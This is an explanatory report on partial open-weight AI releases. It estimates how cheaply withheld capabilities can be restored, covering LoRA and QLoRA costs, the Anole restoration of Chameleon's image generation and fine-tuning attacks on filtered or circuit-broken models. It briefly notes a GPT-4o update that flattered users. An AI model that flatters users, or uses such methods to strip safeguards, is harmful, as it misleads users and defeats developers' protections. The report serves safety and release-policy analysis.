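# How the cost of restoring withheld AI capabilities falls after an open release

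## Partial open releases and the cost of restoring what was withheld

A *partial release* is the publication of an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, but that lacks some ability or part of the developer's own version. For instance, the public copy may be unable to draw pictures, although the developer's copy draws them well. One argument for partial release is that rebuilding the missing ability would cost more than nearly all outsiders would spend. The strength of this argument depends on how high the cost is and how long it stays that high.

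### Weights, training and publication

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, computes its output by combining an input with a very long list of stored numbers, called *weights* or parameters. A training procedure sets these weights by giving the model many examples and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to bring its output closer to the desired one.

Developers usually train language models in two stages. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge there. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that training the larger of the two language models it documents, both of which the company published, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting those chips would cost about $4.2 million. *Fine-tuning* is a much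 shorter, later round of training on a small set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or writing in a language that the original data barely covered. It costs less because it starts from weights that already hold most of what the task needs. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, judged in its report on published weights that customising a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and it expected the gap to widen.

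An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a release open publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. For anyone who wants to change the model, though, the weights are the valuable part, since they are the product of the spending on training.

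Open releases are also impossible to take back. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. For example, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update flattered users to excess (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Removing the files from the site that hosts them would not delete the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. Mistral AI, a French developer, released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that if attackers retrain the model for harmful ends, the company can neither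 add safeguards nor revoke access.

### What developers leave out

A developer can publish a model that handles several kinds of material, or *modalities*, such as text, images and sound, with one modality disabled. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced the release of "key components" of Chameleon, a family of models that read and produce both text and images, but the public version came without image generation.

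A developer can also withhold a component of a model. Many models combine several networks, one of which may be an *encoder*, which turns raw input such as a recording into numbers that the rest of the model can use. The full version of Voxtral, a text-to-speech model from Mistral AI, can imitate a speaker's voice from a short recording. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model on the vLLM serving software, states that the public weights lack the encoder this requires, so users are limited to built-in voices. The withheld component may instead be the *base model*, meaning the weights after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. If a developer publishes only the fine-tuned version, outsiders have to work from weights that it has already shaped to its own purposes.

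Finally, the developer can prevent a capability from forming by *filtering* the pretraining data to remove the text from which the model would have learned it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, targeting hazardous knowledge about biosecurity in particular. For a fair comparison, "the developer's own version" here has to mean the model that the same training would have produced on unfiltered text, which the developer may never have built.

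Developers may withhold parts of a model for commercial as well as safety reasons, but the motive doesn't affect how hard those parts are to rebuild. Mistral AI's download page for *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs anyone who wants to customise voices to the company's hosted service, so withholding the encoder may protect a product as well as limit misuse.

### Restoration, and how good is good enough

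*Restoration* means rebuilding a withheld capability from the published parts, to a stated level of quality. Most of the difficulty is in the level of quality. Restoring voice cloning could mean building a speech model that catches a speaker's accent and pitch, or one that produces a clone the speaker's family cannot tell from the original. A cost estimate is nearly meaningless unless it specifies which, because the rough copy may cost a small fraction of what the good one does.

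Papers differ in the level of performance they count as restoring a capability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained small language models on text with medical content removed, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They then fine-tuned these models on medical articles until their prediction error on such text equalled that of matching models trained on unfiltered text, and measured cost by the amount of fine-tuning required. Using the same target throughout let them compare methods of withholding. At their largest size, a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase learned knowledge, needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to catch up as a model trained without the medical words. However, a model that matches the baseline's prediction error might still do worse at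 answering a patient's question.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a general definition of recovery time as the number of training updates that the fastest permitted method needs to reach a chosen error threshold. A stricter threshold can only lengthen this time, and permitting more methods can only shorten it. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), who restored image generation to Chameleon in *ANOLE*, judged the result informally by looking at sample pictures, so they did not measure how close it came to Meta's own version.

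### What the cost consists of

The *restoration cost* is the compute, data, skilled labour and time needed to restore a withheld capability by the least demanding known method. These four behave differently, and combining them into one estimate hides much of that difference.

Compute is the easiest cost to calculate, because it is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rent per chip. This cost can be tiny for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that even when a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps (each step adjusts the weights once), running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

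The same researchers say that nobody yet knows how much the need for training data limits people trying to restore a capability. The limit surely depends on the subject. Rathi and Radford took their medical articles from a public collection, so their data cost almost nothing, but someone restoring a capability that little has been published about would have to produce the examples or pay experts to write them.

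Most of the skilled labour goes into finding settings that work. Even for an ordinary fine-tuning run, someone has to choose the algorithm, number of steps and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), and the contents of the dataset also matter a great deal. For each model, Rathi and Radford report the learning rate that reached the target in the fewest steps. That is the right figure for the most efficient known method, but it leaves out the runs someone had to try and discard to find it.

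Someone restoring a withheld capability can spend more money to rent extra chips and train faster, but cannot always collect data faster. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, that the durations of sequential tasks add up, while parallel tasks take as long as the slowest one. If gathering data takes ten weeks and training then takes one, doubling the chips saves half a week out of eleven.

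If time is set aside as a separate constraint, a short formula holds the rest:

C(q, t) = the minimum, over all methods m in M(t) that reach quality q, of h(m) × p(t) + d(m, t) + l(m, t)

Here M(t) is the list of methods known at date t, h(m) is the number of chip-hours that method m uses, p(t) is the price of a chip-hour on that date, and d and l are the costs of data and labour. Much published evidence covers only one of these terms, or a proxy for one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers' results are hard to compare because some count tokens and others count steps, compute or effort. Each of these counts must also be multiplied by a price to give a cost in money.

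### A rule based on cost

A *restoration-cost criterion* is a rule that allows a partial release only if the restoration cost exceeds a set amount. Suppose a developer wants to publish a speech model without its encoder and has set the amount at $100,000. Its engineers estimate that rebuilding the encoder to its original quality would cost $1 million: $600,000 for compute, $250,000 for recordings and $150,000 for engineering labour. The estimate is ten times the set amount, so the rule allows the release.

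The verdict depends on the estimates used. If a rough encoder, good enough for most misuse, would cost $80,000, then the same rule with this lower target forbids the release. The verdict also depends on how the cost divides between computation and everything else. If computation became free, $400,000 would remain for recordings and labour, and the model would still pass. This remainder is the *cost floor*, the part of the restoration cost that cheaper computation does not remove. The floor can still fall, since data and labour can become cheaper for other reasons.

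The criterion also considers only one route to the capability. People who want to clone voices need not restore this particular model if another one already does the job. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. NTIA based its analysis on it, but warned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applied a similar test, asking whether the company's Inkling models would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. In Commey's model, a would-be misuser who is denied the release finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate λ per year, so the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). At the model's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, 0.95, that chance is about 39 per cent after one year and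 15 per cent after two. The rate is an illustrative assumption, and Commey defines "adequate" separately for each capability, because a model that can replace another at finding software flaws may be no replacement at carrying out an intrusion. A high restoration cost therefore protects very little when good substitutes are plentiful, but it may be the main remaining obstacle when there are none.

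### The date on the estimate

The $1 million in the example is a *release-time estimate*, the restoration cost given the methods and prices on the day of release, written C(q, 0) in the formula. If the cost has dropped to $90,000 three years later, the developer's own rule would forbid the release, but the weights are already public. The rule also lacks a *horizon*, the number of years after release for which it is meant to hold. A developer who wants a $100,000 barrier for six months and one who wants it for ten years could reasonably make different decisions from the same estimate.

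An estimate of the cost of restoring a withheld capability can be correct on release day and later become too high. Chips become cheaper, new training methods reach the same quality with less computation, or somebody publishes a dataset that others previously had to assemble themselves.

An estimate of the restoration cost can also be wrong from the start, because a cheaper method already existed and nobody had found it. Past defences against fine-tuning suggest this is a real possibility. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defences that separate teams had attacked held for only several hundred steps. (A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks.) Filtering the training data had seemed sturdier. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained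 without text on dual-use biology, withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. But Rosati and colleagues later compared a filtered model from that study with its unfiltered twin in short training runs. They found that an inexpensive preprocessing step, which left the filtered model's outputs unchanged, nearly closed the gap in how fast the two learned the withheld material. The step needed no extra data or training, so anyone could have used it from the day the models were released.

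In the formula, cheaper chips lower p, and an overlooked method is an entry missing from M(0). A fall in chip prices after the release is clearly a later change, but new methods are harder to classify, because a training method invented in 2028 could often have run on 2026 chips. In practice, a method counts as overlooked if a competent team searching hard before the release would have found it. Developers can pay outsiders to attack the model before publication, which will reveal some overlooked methods and correct the estimate while there is still time to act on it, but testing cannot show what a chip-hour will cost in three years.

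## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and what it saves

Two methods, published in 2021 and 2023, made large open-weight models cheaper to retrain on chips that already existed, so a restoration cost estimated in 2020 would soon have been too high. Both are forms of *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes only a small set of a model's numbers, or a small set added to them. Chern and colleagues took this approach when they restored image generation to Chameleon by training only the output layer. The two methods save a great deal of memory but much less computation, and writers on open releases sometimes confuse the two savings.

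### What full fine-tuning keeps in memory

*Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight. For each training example, a forward pass calculates the model's output. A backward pass then works back from the error to calculate each weight's *gradient*, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. An *optimiser* uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared.

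Fine-tuning all of a model's weights normally requires holding each weight, its gradient and two averages used to update it in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the training. The conference slides for *QLoRA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, count 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 8 for the averages, a total of 12. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 840 GB, which takes 36 consumer graphics cards of 24 GB each. Running the same model takes only 2 bytes per weight, or 140 GB. Training also has to store the intermediate results of the calculation, so the real figure can be higher. A 7-billion-weight model needs 84 GB by this count, but *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) gives a requirement of over 100 GB.

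Fine-tuning requires a minimum amount of memory. Someone with one card cannot make up for a shortage by accepting a run that takes 36 times as long, because the model does not fit on the card. They can move parts of the model between the card and the computer's cheaper ordinary memory, but the transfers take time.

### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to avoid most of this. A model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and each layer multiplies its input by such a matrix, W. Full fine-tuning adds to W a change of the same size. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves W as it is and builds the change from two thin matrices:

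W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, but only r × (d + k) numbers determine it. The number r is the *rank*, and the pair of thin matrices is an *adapter*.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. This restricts the possible changes to the matrix. Every column of the change, BA, is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough because earlier research had found that pretrained language models could learn new tasks with weight changes confined to a small subspace.

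B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the published one. After training, the user can add BA to W once, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. LoRA trained about 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning did, but memory use fell only from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. LoRA removed nearly all the gradients and running averages, but the frozen weights still had to be kept in memory, and at 2 bytes each they take up 350 GB.

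### Storing the weights in four bits

*Quantisation* shrinks the model itself. It rounds each weight to the nearest entry in a short list of allowed values and stores only that entry's position in the list. The *QLoRA* slides give a small example in which the four allowed values are −1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. To store the numbers 10, −3, 5 and 4, the computer divides them by the largest, giving 1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, then rounds the results to 1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by 10 again gives 10, 3, 5 and 5. Each number now takes two bits, but rounding has changed −3 to 3 and 4 to 5.

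Four bits allow only 16 values. Pretrained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues (2023) placed more of the 16 values near zero, where most weights lie. At four bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take 35 GB instead of 140 GB.

Weights stored in 4 bits are too coarse to train directly, and earlier quantisation methods worked for running models but failed in training. QLoRA freezes the 4-bit weights and trains 16-bit adapters beside them. When a layer runs, the software expands that layer's weights back to 16 bits and multiplies as usual.

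| Method | Memory per weight of the model | Model with 70 billion weights | Consumer cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12 bytes | 840 GB | 36 |
| LoRA | 2.2 bytes | 154 GB | 8 |
| QLoRA | 0.65 bytes | 46 GB | 2 |

These are the slides' own totals. The entries they list for QLoRA add up to slightly more, about 49 GB.

Dettmers and colleagues used the method to train a chatbot with 65 billion weights in 24 hours on one professional GPU with 48 GB of memory. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100, that comes to $48. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chatbot reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on 80 prompts, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The researchers warn that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy measures of ability, so the score does not establish that the chatbot was as capable as ChatGPT.

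The QLoRA paper claims that its method loses no performance compared with full fine-tuning, but it tests this directly mainly on models of up to 3 billion weights. For models of 7 to 65 billion weights, it mostly compares QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA. QLoRA averaged 53.1 per cent and 16-bit LoRA 53.0 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Full fine-tuning at 65 billion weights was beyond the researchers' hardware, so parity at that size is an inference from these two separate comparisons.

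### Computation falls by only a third

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that training fewer parameters reduces the total computation. The reduction is small because every training example still has to pass through the whole model, so training 128 times fewer parameters does not mean using 128 times less computation.

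Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the multiplications needed to train one N-by-N weight matrix on one token. The forward pass takes N². The backward pass takes N² to carry the error signal to the previous layer and another N² to compute the weight gradients, so full fine-tuning takes 3N². LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, since it still needs the error signal to train the adapters in earlier layers. The adapter adds 6NR multiplications, where R is its rank, so LoRA takes 2N² + 6NR in total.

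With N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA needs 33.9 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million, or 67 per cent, even though it trains 128 times fewer parameters. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) derives the same leading terms, a ratio of two to three. Hu and colleagues measured a similar saving on GPT-3, where each GPU processed 43.1 tokens per second with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so each token took about a quarter less time. Quantisation removes none of these multiplications, because the software restores the weights to 16 bits before using them. The *QLoRA* slides conclude that the method makes fine-tuning "18x cheaper", but the 18 is the ratio of memory used, 840 GB to 46 GB.

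In the formula for restoration cost, the chip-hours h(m) fall by about a third, and probably by more where full fine-tuning would spread the model over dozens of cards that spend time exchanging data. The bigger change is that the job can run on smaller machines. Renting 36 cards for an hour costs the same as renting one card for 36 hours, but only a job that fits on one card can be run either way. A job that fits on one or two cards can run on a home computer, and nobody needs to know how to split a model across a cluster. This lowers the labour term and the minimum sum needed to start, but does not change the data term.

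### Where LoRA matches full fine-tuning and where it falls short

These savings reduce the restoration cost only if parameter-efficient fine-tuning reaches the required quality. Early evidence that it did was weak. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis which found that such reports had used the same data to pick the best version of a model and to measure its score, and had rarely tested whether differences were statistically significant. It also cites a 2023 comparison on more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, a small language model.

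Thinking Machines' experiments from September 2025 were more careful. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. They searched for the best learning rate in every setting and measured prediction error. At high ranks, the error fell along nearly the same curve as with full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it followed that curve for a while and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

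They explain this by *capacity*, the amount of information an adapter can hold. Earlier research had found that networks can store about two bits per weight, and memorising ordinary text takes roughly one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million and could hold something like 100 million tokens. This estimate is rough, because the two-bit figure comes from artificial datasets and learning a skill takes less capacity than memorising its examples. Still, it shows the scale at which rank starts to matter, and a pretraining run of trillions of tokens is far beyond it. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found this limit when it tested adapters on writing up clinical conversations. With 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, adapters of rank 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning,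 while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000.

Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning also depends on how it is set up. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Dettmers and colleagues and Thinking Machines both found that this falls short, and that the other layers, which hold most of the weights, need adapters too. Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and the company's *lora primer* notes that people often keep the old rate by mistake. With large batches (many examples per step), LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, although both methods did best with small batches. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) adds that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is. Publishing these settings reduced the labour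 needed by everyone who came later.

Adapters are worse at adding new knowledge than at changing a model's behaviour. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* summarises experiments on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning both at following instructions and at continued pretraining, meaning further training on a large body of raw text. Adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning only at following instructions. Continued pretraining is the closer analogy for restoring a subject that a developer filtered out of the training data, so the memory savings may not carry over in full to that case.

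Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on three tasks with three models of 1 to 3 billion weights, tuning the settings for each. When the task was to learn facts that contradicted the models' earlier training, full fine-tuning beat every LoRA rank from 8 to 128 by at least 4.17 points on all three models. On medical exam questions, rank-128 LoRA won by 2.3 to 4.0 points, and on translating questions into database queries, the best LoRA setting came within a point of full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues caution that these are single scores and do not establish a general rule about kinds of task.

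The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on facts looks smaller beside the total gain. For the middle-sized model, full fine-tuning raised the score by about 58 points, and the best LoRA run achieved about 93 per cent of that. This is sufficient if the restored model only has to be nearly as good, but not if it has to reach full parity. The reason for the gap is unsettled. Tang and colleagues took the finished weight changes from full fine-tuning and compressed them to rank 128. Of the three tasks, the changes for facts compressed best, yet compressing them lowered the score the most, so the size of the change alone cannot explain where LoRA performs worse.

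Partial releases often withhold a modality, but most of this evidence concerns text. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) tested image-type networks on acoustic data. Over three runs, training an adapter with 0.26 per cent as many parameters as the larger network gave results indistinguishable from training all 300 million weights. The difference was 0.018 with an uncertainty of 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a modest real gap could have gone undetected. Earlier single runs had suggested that how the two methods compared depended on the size of the network, but the effect disappeared when the runs were repeated.

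*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the ones that succeed. Thinking Machines found that LoRA equalled full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. They attribute this to how little information each attempt provides, about one bit for right or wrong. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million numbers in which to store them. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) similarly finds that when reinforcement learning changes all the weights, the rank-1 part of the change contains most of the improvement in reasoning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a project that used LoRA with reinforcement learning to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9.

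Later experiments have qualified this result. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) disputes that the lowest ranks are enough and recommends a moderate one. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), high-rank adapters sometimes collapsed abruptly during training, and larger batches alone did not stabilize them. A constant learning rate, which had been stable for Thinking Machines at large batch sizes, failed at a batch size of 64. The paper attributes the difference in results to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings, and identifies no rank at which LoRA always fails. Someone restoring a capability by reinforcement learning can therefore expect LoRA to work at a modest rank, though perhaps only after some failed runs.

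Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when their test scores are equal. This does not matter to someone who needs only a given test score, but it is a reason to test a restored model on more than the task it was trained for.

### What remains to be saved

According to the slides, LoRA cut memory use by a factor of 5.5 and 4-bit storage cut it by a further factor of 3.3, for a combined drop of about 18-fold. Each saving can be made only once. LoRA, for example, already removes the gradients and running averages for almost all the weights. A competent restoration estimate made in 2026 already includes both methods, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the 18-fold drop to later years.

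The next step in quantisation would be 2-bit weights. For the 70-billion model, this would shrink the weights from 35 GB to 17.5 GB, but the remaining 11 GB or so of memory use would not change, so the total would fall from 46 GB to about 29 GB, a factor of 1.6. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a better starting point for adapters on quantised models, which improved most on existing methods at 2 bits. Smaller adapters would save almost no memory. In Dettmers and colleagues' example of a 7-billion-weight model, the adapter takes 26 MB and the 4-bit model 5,048 MB.

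Computation has even less room to fall. In the worked example above, the adapter accounts for about 1 per cent of the multiplications, and the rest come from passing each token forward and back through the frozen weights. Much larger savings would require a different kind of training. Chan and colleagues mention optimisers that skip the backward pass as a promising way to save memory, but any large saving in computation would have to come from using fewer examples or a smaller model.

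The quality of parameter-efficient fine-tuning may still improve. Tastan and colleagues' *LoFT* substantially narrows the gap to full fine-tuning by making the optimiser behave as if it were updating all the weights. But such improvements do not always transfer to other kinds of training. According to *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization*, two LoRA variants that help when a model learns from example answers can do worse than plain LoRA in reinforcement learning. If a parameter-efficient method could teach a model new knowledge as well as full fine-tuning does, people restoring a filtered subject would gain the 18-fold memory saving that people teaching a model new habits have had since 2023.

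Growth in model size offsets some of the savings. Thinking Machines says the leading language models have more than a trillion weights. At QLoRA's 0.65 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs 650 GB, or 28 consumer cards, not far below the 36 that full fine-tuning needs for a 70-billion-weight model.

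## Capabilities hidden in the released weights and capabilities that are missing

How much training it takes to restore a withheld capability depends mostly on how the developer withheld it. Sometimes the published weights still hold the capability and the developer has only blocked its use. Removing the block can cost almost nothing. In other cases the weights never held the capability, so anyone who wants it has to teach it to the model. That takes examples as well as computation, and the need for examples can keep the minimum cost high.

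### Chameleon and Anole

Chameleon, the Meta model that lost its image generation before publication, learned during pretraining to predict image tokens along with text tokens. A separate network converts each picture into a sequence of these image tokens, drawn from a fixed list, and a decoder can turn a predicted sequence back into a picture.

In June 2024 Meta published versions with 7 and 34 billion weights under a research-only licence. They accepted pictures as input but produced only text. Meta (2024) wrote that "we recognize that risks remain" and that it was not releasing the image generation model at that time. It hoped researchers would use the published versions to design ways of detecting and mitigating harm from generative models. In the announcement, Meta did not estimate the cost of restoring image generation or explain how it had disabled the capability, so the cheap restoration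 that followed did not contradict anything it said there.

Within weeks, Chern and colleagues had a version, named Anole, that could generate images. The public model could already describe pictures well, which suggested to them that the body of the network still processed images correctly and that the problem was in the *output layer*, the last step of the model. This layer is a table with one row for each token, and it turns the network's internal state into a score for every token that might come next. Chern and colleagues froze everything except the rows for image tokens.

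Those rows hold about half a per cent of the model's 7 billion weights. Image tokens occupy positions 4 to 8,197 in the list, which makes 8,194 rows. Assuming 4,096 weights per row, the width of Llama models of this size, that is about 34 million weights. Training them took 5,859 images and about 30 minutes on eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip than the H100. Those 4 GPU-hours would cost $8 even at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for the H100.

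### Why a few images were enough

In *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (ICLR Blogposts), the same team plotted the values in Chameleon's output layer. The rows for image tokens looked abnormal, "as if noise has been added", but the abnormal values were gone after fine-tuning. The team inferred from this plot that the damage was confined to the last layer. Meta neither confirmed nor denied this in its announcement.

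A second experiment gives better evidence that the capability was still in the released weights. The researchers started again from the public Chameleon and trained the output layer on only four pictures, all of human faces. The resulting model could draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. Four portraits cannot teach a network what a camel looks like, so that knowledge must have been in the frozen layers.

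More training images did little to improve the result. Increasing the training set from about 6,000 images to 30,000 brought no noticeable gain in quality. The team then added 100,000 images made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Faces and waterfalls looked somewhat better, but the model still failed to follow parts of its prompts. It left out a requested guitar, just as an earlier version had left the pedestrians out of a city street. It also remained weak on some kinds of subject that appeared in the added images. The researchers concluded that retraining the output layer can bring out capabilities already present in the frozen layers but can add little to them.

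Going beyond this level therefore takes more work. When the team trained all of Chameleon's weights with the settings that had worked for the output layer, the model produced only striped images. Later attempts to train all the weights needed a mixture of text and image data, because training a model on text alone made it lose its other abilities. They also needed changes to how error is measured during training.

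The original evaluation of Anole was only qualitative. In the follow-up, the team restored a larger Chameleon in the same way and reported a gain of roughly 10 per cent on GenEval, which tests how well pictures match their prompts. That figure compares two restored models, not a restored model with the version Meta kept. The compute cost was about $8 if restoration means producing varied, attractive pictures, but the Anole experiments do not establish the cost of matching Meta's version.

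Even so, the first figure matters for estimates of how the cost changes over time. Cheaper chips can take almost nothing off a compute bill of $8, and four images are close to the smallest dataset anyone could use. Most of the cost of Anole was skilled labour spent guessing where the block was. An estimate of, say, $100,000 would already have been wrong at release.

### Telling a hidden capability from a missing one

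Chameleon is unusual because the block was in one layer, but there are many looser parallels in language models. *Safety fine-tuning*, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, changes behaviour more than knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place. Rathi and Radford similarly conclude from the failures of unlearning that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in a base model.

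The four-portrait experiment suggests a way to check whether a capability is hidden in a model's weights or missing from them. If training on unrelated examples brings the capability back, the model already had it. *Deep Ignorance* reports a check of this kind on biology knowledge. Some of the models had learned the material and then gone through *circuit breaking*, a later round of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Others had never seen the material because it had been filtered out of their pretraining text. Both kinds were then fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with no special connection to the subject. The circuit-breaking defence quickly stopped working, while the filtered models knew no more about the withheld subject than before.

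A developer can run this check before release. A positive result shows that the capability is in the weights and costs little to restore. A negative result is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, since a different kind of training might have brought it out.

### Knowledge the model never learned

The *Deep Ignorance* models show how much further training it can take to add a missing capability. The researchers pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. For one version, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology words, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. For a more selective version, they passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which selected the ones to keep. This filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the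 model, and scores on unrelated tests did not fall.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used public multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Many could be answered without knowing the biology. Choosing the longest option, for example, was right 46 per cent of the time. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version of the test without the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version.

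The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, about 305 million tokens, while defences added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much. The researchers did not consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and expertise to run thousands more.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step run training all the weights takes about 10 hours on an H200 chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. It describes 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models were still resistant at that point. The $50 is therefore better read as an amount that was not enough than as the cost of restoration.

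Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without proteins from viruses, on about 315 billion tokens each. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. At every size, the filtered models matched their unfiltered counterparts at predicting viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the pretraining amount. At the largest size this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

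The team concluded that filtering selectively weakens a model but is not a robust safeguard by itself. They measured how well the models predicted sequences and the effects of mutations, which are stand-ins for a real ability to cause harm. Each model came from a single training run. Still, the result puts the compute cost of restoring a filtered subject in a 3-billion-weight model at under $100, if the data are available.

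### Making missing knowledge harder to relearn

Removing more of the text leaves a model more ignorant at release, but this does not translate directly into a higher restoration cost. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both gaps grew with model size.

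The 7,000 measures how far behind the model starts, but fine-tuning on medical text can close that distance much faster than pretraining would. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models of up to about 1 billion weights, with medicine again as the harmless stand-in. They then fine-tuned the models on medical articles and counted how many tokens each one needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Besides the two kinds of filtering, they tested an unlearning method applied to the document-filtered model after pretraining, and a new method, which they call suppression, that works during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, suppression takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the medical documents that the filter removed.

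| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

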